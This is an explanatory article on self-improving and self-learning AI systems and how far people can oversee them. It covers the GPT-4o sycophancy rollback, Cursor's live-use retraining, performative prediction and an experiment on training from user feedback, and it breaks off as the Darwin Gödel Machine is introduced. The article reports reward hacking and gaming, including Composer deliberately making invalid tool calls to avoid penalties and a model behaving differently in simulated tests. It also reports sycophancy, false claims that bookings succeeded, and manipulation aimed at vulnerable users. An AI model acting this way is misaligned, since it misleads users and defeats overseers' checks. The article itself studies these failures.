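# Self-improving and self-learning AI systems and human control

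## What self-learning and self-improvement are, and what control over them requires

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Usually the learning ends before people start to use the product. A developer trains a model, which sets its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to an input), and then releases it with those weights fixed. The start-up Noeri, which sells an alternative, described most AI as "trained once and then frozen" in a passage that Jack Clark quoted in his newsletter in 2026. This draws the contrast a little too sharply, since developers keep replacing their frozen models with new ones and may train the new ones on records of how people used the old ones.

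A *self-learning system* is one whose later behaviour changes because of data it receives in use, without a person writing the change. A *self-improving system* produces and adopts changes to its own weights, code, memory or tools that are meant to raise its performance. A *successor* is the next version of a system, built wholly or partly by the present one. *Recursive self-improvement* is self-improvement in which the improved system, or its successor, is also better at making the next improvement. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines.

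People often confuse self-learning with self-improvement, but each can occur without the other. A recommendation service that changes in response to its users' clicks is self-learning, but it may be getting worse. A model that writes some of its successor's code contributes to an improvement without changing its own weights.

It also matters whether a change lasts. An *update* is one lasting change to a system's weights, code, memory or tools. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, orders the techniques by how long their effects last. When a model revises its own draft answer, the gain is lost when the conversation ends. Weight changes made on the spot for one user last a session. Changes to the harness (the prompts, tools, stored memories and code around a model) accumulate indefinitely.

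### From learning to recursion

The standard definition of machine learning comes from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook. A program learns from experience *E*, with respect to a class of tasks *T* and a performance measure *P*, if its performance at those tasks, as measured by *P*, improves with *E*. Somebody has to choose *P* before the definition can be applied. A system that changes with incoming data but gets worse by *P* has not learned in Mitchell's sense, although it is still self-learning in the sense above.

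*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of recursion on this definition. The same data usually fit many possible policies (ways of behaving), so a learner needs preferences, called its *inductive bias* (*B*), to choose among them. If *h* is the learned policy and 𝒜 the learning process, then *h* = 𝒜(*B*, *E*). In conventional machine learning, a person sets *B* beforehand by deciding how to gather data, what objective to train for, which kinds of model to consider and how to judge the result.

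Pu and colleagues then add an update function *U*, the procedure that revises *B*. Over successive cycles, numbered *t*, the process looks like this:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1})$$

$$(B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

The first line describes ordinary learning from new experience. In the second, *F* is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. This line is recursive because the current update function, *U*, produces a new update function as well as a new bias, *B*. As the subscripts show, a change to *B* or *U* affects only policies learned in later cycles, so a reviewer who tests the system right after such a change is still testing a policy that the old bias produced.

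In each cycle, the system diagnoses a limitation, proposes revisions, evaluates them, and implements the ones that pass. The process becomes recursive when the system applies these four stages to *U*.

Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent (a model that writes and submits software patches) that keeps submitting patches without testing them.

- In the simplest variant the agent adds an instruction to its own prompt to run tests before submitting. This changes *h*, and a reviewer can read the whole change in a sentence.
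- Another variant changes the rule that selects training examples, so that later training includes more corrected cases of missed tests. This changes *B*. To judge it, someone has to do a trial training run and look at the policy that comes out.
- The recursive variant changes the procedure for revising such selection rules. The old procedure counted failures and proposed a single rule; the new one searches over several candidates. This changes *U*, and evaluating it takes whole trial cycles of improvement.

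In all of these, the task objective, acceptance criteria and resource budget stay fixed, so the agent does not decide what counts as a good patch.

Several established methods are not recursive on this account. Meta-learning (learning how to learn) and AutoML (automated search for learning algorithms and their settings) both revise parts of *B*, but they do so under a fixed rule that a person wrote. Promptbreeder, a 2023 system, evolves both its task prompts and the prompts that mutate them, but its top-level procedure does not change.

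A system can also change *U* without getting better at improvement. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates autonomy (who selects and carries out the revisions) from effectiveness (what the revisions achieve). A system could rewrite its improvement procedure with no human help and end up with a worse one. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets a reasonable test: the revised procedure must produce better later improvements than its predecessor did under matched conditions. Few projects in robotics, the subject of that paper, revise the procedure at all, and fewer still demonstrate this gain.

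Much depends on the evaluation stage. The *training signal* is the score or feedback that determines which behaviour an update strengthens, and *reward hacking* means raising that score without doing what it was meant to measure. Chen and colleagues rank signals from strongest to weakest, starting with formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, and ending with a model's own evaluation of its work. They find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal is stronger. They also cite Huang and colleagues' finding that language models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse.

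Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended recursion, in which the system also modifies the criteria it is judged by. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed concern bounded self-refinement. This offers limited reassurance because, as they point out, work inside the leading AI companies is visible only through what those companies publish.

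### What companies mean by the term

The newspaper Mint reported in September 2026 that some of the companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others use it only when AI does the work fully autonomously.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses one of the stricter definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI). It reserves the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to something much weaker in Anthropic's research agenda, namely signs that AI was helping to speed up AI research. The newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*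 (2026) treated RSI as a matter of degree, referring to "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI", but did not define it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the post never expands the acronym.

Researchers similarly disagree about what counts as self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the resulting systems help more. It lists better code and designs, better data, and division of labour among several AI systems as separate routes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's older usage, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts it, requires growth in the system's capacity to improve, not only in its performance at tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the process can run through people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, and need not be one AI rewriting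 itself.

So "early signs" and "not there yet" can both accurately describe the same laboratory in the same month. It is more useful to ask which parts of the work people still do. The strict definition is less helpful for questions of control because it applies only once nobody is involved, which leaves out the years in which people are involved less and less.

### Loops, and where the data comes from

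A heater on a timer runs for an hour each morning whether the room is cold or not. That is an open loop, because the timer gets no information about the result. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, switches the heater on if the reading is low, and measures again, so its next reading includes the effect of the heat it has just added. The thermostat and heater form a *closed loop*, in which the results of a system's actions come back as input and change what it does next.

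A feedback loop involves learning only when the returning data changes the system's rule for responding, as when developers train a chatbot's next update on users' reactions to its answers. An ordinary thermostat does not learn, because it always responds to its readings by the same rule.

Chen and colleagues use "closed" in a second sense, for a loop in which the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. They call a loop "human-on-the-loop" when the signal is automatic but people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment, and "human-in-the-loop" when a person reviews every change. In the thermostat sense, a loop can be closed even if a person signs off each update. Anyone proposing to restrict closed-loop AI has to specify which sense they mean.

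What comes back depends on the *data-gathering infrastructure*, the standing means by which data reaches a system. The main kinds are:

- logs of use, which hold conversations, ratings, clicks, and records of which suggestions a user kept or deleted;
- web crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically;
- stores of other models' output, which developers use as training examples or as grades;
- test environments that run a system's code and record whether it worked;
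- cameras and other sensors in the physical world;
- laboratory instruments, which in an automated laboratory measure the results of experiments that the system itself selected.

People have more control over some sources of the data a system learns from than others. An engineer can choose which sites a crawler visits but not what millions of users click on.

The worry about this dates back to at least 2015. In a press release that June, the consultancy Gartner (2015) observed that human operators once controlled what computers knew of the physical world because the operators "fed" them data. Gartner said that networks of sensors and cheap devices were now collecting data with no direct human involvement beyond switching them on. Stephen Prentice, a Gartner vice president, called this collection "uncontrollable", with no option to turn it off. But he also said that even with machines that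 actively learn, "humans can choose to remain in control".

Gartner advises corporate technology chiefs, and the release advertised a report to them, so it is better evidence that the worry existed than that it was justified. The release also forecast more than 25 billion connected devices by 2020, but the argument does not depend on that number. The argument's weak point is that it nearly equates collecting data with learning from it. Sensor data does not change a model until someone trains the model on it or sets up a process that does so automatically. People can still intervene at that step, and Prentice did not explain what choosing to remain in control would involve.

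### What control consists of

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that achieving goals reliably requires a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. *Oversight* of an AI system is people's ability to see what the system does and how it changes, to judge both, and to stop or reverse them, so it has the same three parts as that loop.

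Besides such a loop, control requires what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called "variety", a requirement Chin and colleagues adopt. It means that a controller must have enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the thing it controls. A heating system too weak for a blizzard fails this test, and so does a powerful one that reads the temperature once a year. The second failure seems more relevant to self-learning systems. If a system updates every few hours and people review it every few months, the reviewers are mostly looking at versions that have already been replaced.

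The decision-maker also needs a good model of what it is trying to steer, a condition that comes from Ashby's work with Roger Conant. A developer's understanding of a system comes largely from tests on earlier versions, and each update makes those tests a slightly worse guide to the current one.

Each part of the loop can fail separately. Sensing can be slow. *Detection delay*, the time between a harmful update taking effect and a person noticing it, is longer when the measure being watched changes only after the harm has spread. Deciding can fail because people don't agree on what counts as harm, or because the available scores look good. Deciding is even harder when *misalignment*, a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend, also produces good scores.

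Intervention can fail because people lack the means to intervene or because they are unwilling to. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a controller can do from what it will do. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, made a similar point in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* in October 2026. He said that there might be mechanisms for reversing course on self-improving AI, but that people might collectively be unwilling to use them because the benefits would be hard to give up.

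### Predicting outputs, predicting change, setting bounds

"Can people predict what this system will do?" has several meanings, and an answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to another.

Even a frozen model's next output is hard to predict. People mostly manage without predicting it by testing the model many times and relying on it to behave much as it did in the tests when it gets similar inputs next month.

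That reliance fails for a self-learning system, where the harder problem is to predict what the system will become. In the notation of Pu and colleagues, someone who knows *h*, *B* and *U* completely still lacks the *E* and *F* that have yet to arrive. Predicting a system that learns from its users requires forecasting what those users will do, including how they will react to changes in the system's behaviour. Recursion makes prediction harder still, because the *U* that the forecaster studied goes out of date. Zittrain calls this "vertical" uncertainty. He notes that each generation might refine the definition of "better" for the next, so descendants a few generations on could differ greatly from the original. He also describes "horizontal" uncertainty, which comes from models communicating with one another and is hard to detect by testing a single model before release.

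People can also set bounds on what a system can become, without forecasting how it will change. A heater's maximum output limits how hot a room can get, whatever happens to the thermostat. The fixed objective, acceptance criteria and budget in the coding-agent example set similar bounds. Bounds seem the most promising of these approaches for systems that change quickly, but they hold only while updates cannot alter them. Pu and colleagues warn that an improvement mechanism able to modify auditing or rollback procedures may undermine oversight itself. Bounds can also restrict the improvement mechanism tightly and still allow large changes in behaviour. An agent allowed to edit only its own prompt can still become a very different agent.

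### Five questions for any system that changes itself

1. *What data comes in, and who chooses it?* The answer may be a developer, the users, an outsider who wants to influence the system, or the system itself through its own actions.
2. *What changes?* A stored memory, a prompt, the weights and the update procedure differ in how long a change lasts and in how easily a person can inspect it.
3. *Who judges that the change is an improvement?* Where an automatic score does the judging, the question moves back to who chose the score, and whether the system can alter it or game it.
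4. *How long does a fault go unnoticed?* This depends on how often people look, and on whether they are measuring the thing that went wrong.
5. *Can people undo it?* Restoring an earlier version requires that someone kept one, and it does not retrieve whatever the faulty version has already passed on to its users, to the web, or to another model's training data.

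## Products that learn from their users: GPT-4o in 2025 and Cursor's coding models

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn how to talk from its users. Within a day they had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Many of Tay's users were trying to corrupt it, and people can still do this to a model whose developer trains it on users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can put false information into the answers everyone gets. Keeping control is in some ways easier during a deliberate attack than when users simply reward what they like, because people mostly agree after an attack that something went wrong.

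### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025). OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. By then it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

OpenAI starts each update with a model already trained on a large body of text. It trains the model further on examples of good responses and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes responses like those that score well more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights determine what the model does when the signals conflict.

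The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model handled memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (flattering users and agreeing with them). OpenAI didn't publish the weights of the reward signals or the result of training without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

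*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, classes sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. People tend to rate agreement highly, so a reward model trained on their ratings learns to score it highly too, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to agree with users to get a higher score.

OpenAI ran its usual checks on the new version. The results of offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

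The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had trained the model on. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will probably do well on that measure whether or not it has become a better model.

OpenAI asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new version of the model, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some of the testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI relied on the numbers over these impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

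The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes users' complaints about the model's new manner. One user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and got them. OpenAI watched the early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the behaviour was not what it wanted. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took around 24 hours.

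The rollback worked because OpenAI had kept the old weights, but it came too late for users who had already followed the model's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future.

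In its first statement, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback, and it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That should help reduce flattery that people tire of. But long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, so a fault in a signal based on it could take longer to notice.

### Cursor's retraining on live use

A company that updates its model five times a year has time to examine each update. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, releases new versions of its models within hours. All the figures below for its products come from the company itself.

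Cursor began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, written with two colleagues at the company, put the volume at over 400 million requests a day. Cursor scores each suggestion by whether the user accepts it. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

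$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. So a model that maximises this reward stays silent when it is less sure than that.

To improve the model Cursor uses a standard result, the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *J* for its average reward, π for the probability that it takes action *a* (such as making a particular suggestion) when the code is in state *s*, and *R* for the reward. The average on the right must cover actions that the current model took. After an update, the stored records come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect new ones. In September 2025, a cycle of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The cycle is short partly because the method requires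 data from the current model, so a rule that required a week of review between versions would make this kind of training much less practical.

Jain reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to comparable use, users accepted about the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

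Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that reads files, edits code and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from people's interactions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for significant regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

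In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The quality measures are also probably close to what Cursor rewards in training, so they partly share the weakness of OpenAI's A/B test.

Jackson and colleagues also reported two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and it learned to do so deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

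In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it got no penalty for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Programmers often want such questions, so a single conversation would have looked fine, but the share of responses containing edits was falling sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. The company did not say how long that took.

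Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users who are trying to get work done will complain, which in effect turns each hack into a bug report. This seems right for broken tool calls. But it depends, as they say, on the reward capturing what users want, and the GPT-4o episode shows that even honest ratings can fail to do this. Code has an advantage here because users have a reason to complain about a program that fails, but not about a flattering answer.

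Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one. That is a good reason to train on real use and to put less trust in the simulated tests run before each release.

### How many versions go out before anyone notices

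Detection delay divided by update interval gives the number of updates that a company releases before it notices a fault. For GPT-4o the delay was about 72 hours, from the start of the rollout on Thursday to OpenAI's conclusion on Sunday. At the pace of Cursor's releases:

| Update interval | Updates in 72 hours |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's major updates, roughly ten weeks | 0.04 |
| Composer, 5 hours | about 14 |
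| Tab, 1.5 to 2 hours | 36 to 48 |

Counting from the end of the rollout on Friday instead gives about 10 updates for Composer. Counting from the start of the rollout until the rollback was complete, about five days later, gives 24. All of these figures assume that Cursor releases a new version every five hours. That is the shortest interval it reports, and some versions presumably fail their tests.

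The larger problem is that the delay used in the calculation comes from a different product. Half a billion people had access to GPT-4o, and its manner changed over a day or two, so users could compare the new manner with the one they remembered. Users would see no such contrast if a change were spread over 14 small updates, and they would probably take longer to notice it. But Cursor gets most of its feedback within an hour, and people might notice a coding fault that breaks their programs much sooner than users noticed GPT-4o's flattery.

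The number is also based on the assumption that a fault enters once and stays the same size. If the fault is in the reward, every later update strengthens it, as happened with Composer's clarifying questions. Tests that compare each version with the previous one may miss this. If they pass any version whose score on some quality has fallen by less than 0.5%, the score could fall by nearly 7% over fourteen releases without any release failing.

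Frequent releases make reversal easier in one way, because the company can already replace a model within hours. But it has to work out which recent version was the last good one, and going back to that version loses any later improvements.

### Why the system's past shapes its future data

Users respond to the system as well as supplying the data it learns from. A programmer who accepts a suggestion changes the code that the next suggestion depends on, and someone who is regularly flattered may come to expect it.

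*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical treatment of *performative* predictions, which influence what they predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the settings of a model, ℓ its error on a piece of data *Z*, and 𝒟(θ) the distribution of data that results when people use that model. The framework distinguishes two kinds of solution:

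$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

$$\theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable model fits the data it has brought about better than any other model would. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that the data a stable model induces cannot refute it. The best model has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data it would produce.

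A hypothetical news site has equal numbers of sports fans and other readers. Without any influence from the site's predictions, fans click on a match report 70% of the time and the others 30%. The site predicts a click rate of 50% plus θ for fans and 50% minus θ for the rest, and uses these predictions to arrange the page. For each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50%, the arrangement moves the true click rate 0.2 points in the same direction.

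The site trains its first model on readers whom its predictions have not yet influenced, and the model predicts that fans will click 70% of the time. Once the model is in use, fans click 74% of the time. The site retrains the model, which now predicts 74%, and the click rate rises to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the click rate both reach 75%. Retraining then no longer changes the model, so θ = 0.25 is a stable point, with an average squared error of 0.1875.

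A model that predicts 83.3% for fans (θ = 1/3) does better. Fans influenced by it click only 76.7% of the time, so this prediction is too high, yet the model's average squared error is 0.1833. The model pushes the two groups further apart, which makes each reader easier to predict, and this lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it. The arithmetic comes from a biased-coin example by Perdomo and colleagues, with the initial difference μ and the strength of influence ε both set to 0.2. In general, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the best point is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

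The stable point is already troubling for oversight, because the site's predictions are exactly right and a check of their accuracy would find no fault. The current data do not show that fans used to click 70% of the time. Detecting the change requires an earlier record or a group of readers whom the model does not influence. "Best" refers only to the site's error, and readers might well prefer the site that left them alone.

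Retraining does not always settle down like this. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with one bottom) and if small changes in the model cause only small enough changes in the data. Without these conditions, it can fail to converge. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even an approximately stable point can be intractable to find when the model's influence on the data is only slightly too strong. Some problems have no stable point at all. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) offers a way round this. The operator picks at random among several models, and the mixture can be stable on average even when no single model is.

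These results are more useful for identifying what may go wrong with a chatbot than for predicting it. Training a large language model does not meet the convexity condition. The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but people may react differently to a flattering chatbot after a month than they did on the first day.

Ordinary retraining does not find the exaggerating model in the example, because each round takes the data as given. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated when a learning system would find such a solution. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. An algorithm has an incentive to cause this shift whenever doing so would raise its score. They call the incentive *hidden* if the algorithm would not learn to act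 on it even with unlimited capacity and training. They tested whether changing the training method could reveal hidden incentives.

In one test, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A program that counts only its present reward should defect, and simple ones did. The researchers then put these programs inside population-based training, which runs many of them in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each still learned only from its present reward. Those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores at the time of selection, so the training kept them.

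Krueger and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated news service, where seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic and readers who dislike the top article come back less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. Only learners with more than 60% accuracy showed the effect. As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment so that no learner could benefit from the changes it had made. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

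Companies make a similar selection by hand. If a team trains several versions and keeps the one that does best in a trial with users, a version that changes its users in ways that improve its results is more likely to be kept, even if nothing in its training rewarded changing them. Whether this happens noticeably in real products is an open question, because Krueger and colleagues built the drift into their simulated readers and measured only how training changed it.

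### An experiment with simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on user ratings changes a language model. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers converted the users' reactions into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They then trained the model on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which uses individual examples marked good or bad and doesn't require side-by-side comparisons. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest ratings, since a company would presumably release that one.

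The 128,000 opening prompts covered four kinds of use:

| Setting | Opening prompts | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk with users drawn to harmful behaviour | 76,800 | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking a trip with a tool that returns an error | 12,800 | To claim that the booking had worked, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | 25,600 | To leave out the drawbacks |
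| Political questions | 12,800 | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, though the original model had shown little of it except in some of the advice conversations. Versions of Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

In these runs every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy-like conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-like runs with a mix of users, most of whom rewarded sound advice. When only 2% were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from what they wrote about themselves and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating the other 98% properly.

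This is a problem for any method of oversight that relies on averages. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with a user population in which 2% were exploitable. An A/B test would probably show a small improvement in satisfaction.

Safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved scores on the safety tests. Using GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, which is harder to catch.

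Reading the model's written reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

The main objection to the experiment is that all its users were simulated. Simulated users rate consistently, but real ratings are sparse and noisy, so a pattern confined to 2% of users might be hard for a model to learn. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of users to give bad ratings. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings can teach a model to mislead human evaluators about whether its answers are correct.

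Nobody appears to have published a direct replication in 2025 or 2026. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) provides the nearest evidence from a real product. Researchers trained two versions of a chatbot to earn "Love Reactions" from users, giving this goal more weight in one version, and compared both with a baseline. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Love Reactions rose with the weight, but the version with the higher weight began to end conversations unnecessarily. Training on real users' feedback therefore did lead to reward hacking, in a mild form that people could see by reading the responses. The trial did not reproduce the targeting of vulnerable users, which remains a finding from simulated users.

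### Whether the large developers now learn continuously

As of late 2026, no large developer appears to have publicly described continuously updating a general-purpose model's weights from live use, though a company could be doing so without disclosing it. In the published cases, people collect the data, train a new version and decide when to release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights.

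One obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Google has built a prototype called Hope, in which some parts update quickly while others stay mostly fixed. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said in the company's article *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that Hope's results do not resolve forgetting. He also warned that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users, which raises security and consistency problems.

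Cursor comes closest to continuous learning, though it works in batches and tests each batch. Its products have a narrow purpose and get quick feedback. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2 and 2.5 build on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Cursor did not have to create general abilities from scratch.

Other companies may soon run such loops without training a model of their own. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reported in November that customers of Microsoft's Foundry platform can feed experts' ratings of their AI agents into an improvement loop and apply reinforcement learning with their own data. Each improved version becomes the baseline for the next, so small losses can add up here too unless customers also keep comparing new versions with the original.

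Stored memory produces a weaker form of the same loop. The chatbot saves notes about a user and adds them to the prompt in later conversations. The weights stay fixed, but what the user said last month affects today's answer, which affects what the user says next. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could become a stronger form of learning as models accept longer prompts. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the argument that a prompt long enough to hold six months of work experience might remove the need to change the weights.

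When a product displays its notes, users can read and delete them, which is far easier than finding and reversing a change spread across billions of weights. A bad note also affects only one person. But memory makes faults harder for the developer to find, because each user gets a slightly different system and the developer's tests cover almost none of these versions.

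## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

Since a coding agent edits programs, it can also edit its own code. The systems in this section change only their harness and leave the language model's weights frozen. A person can read the harness's code and English instructions, which should make these systems easier to oversee than Cursor's models, whose updates change the weights.

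### Changing only after a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function *u* that scores how well the rest of its working life is likely to go. The proof searcher works through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it can prove that

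$$u(\text{run this rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching})$$

and then it runs the rewrite.

If the machine keeps its present code, it may find a better rewrite later, so a rewrite meets this condition only if it is worth more than waiting. From this, Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine accepts is the best available, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine can rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher.

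Nobody could predict which rewrites a Gödel machine would find, but its designers would know that each one raised the expected value of *u*. This guarantees improvement only as measured by *u*. If *u* counted users' thumbs-up ratings, for example, the machine would provably get better at collecting them.

The machine also has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber acknowledges this limit, which follows partly from Kurt Gödel's result that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and partly from the machine's finite time and memory. For a present-day agent, the limit excludes almost everything of interest. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The effect depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may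 hinder the agent in another. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms that describe how a large language model behaves, which nobody has.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement. It also finds that practical systems no longer rely on proof. They try a change, measure the result, and use a better score as evidence that the change helped.

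### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with an archive containing a single coding agent. The agent is a frozen model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats five steps.

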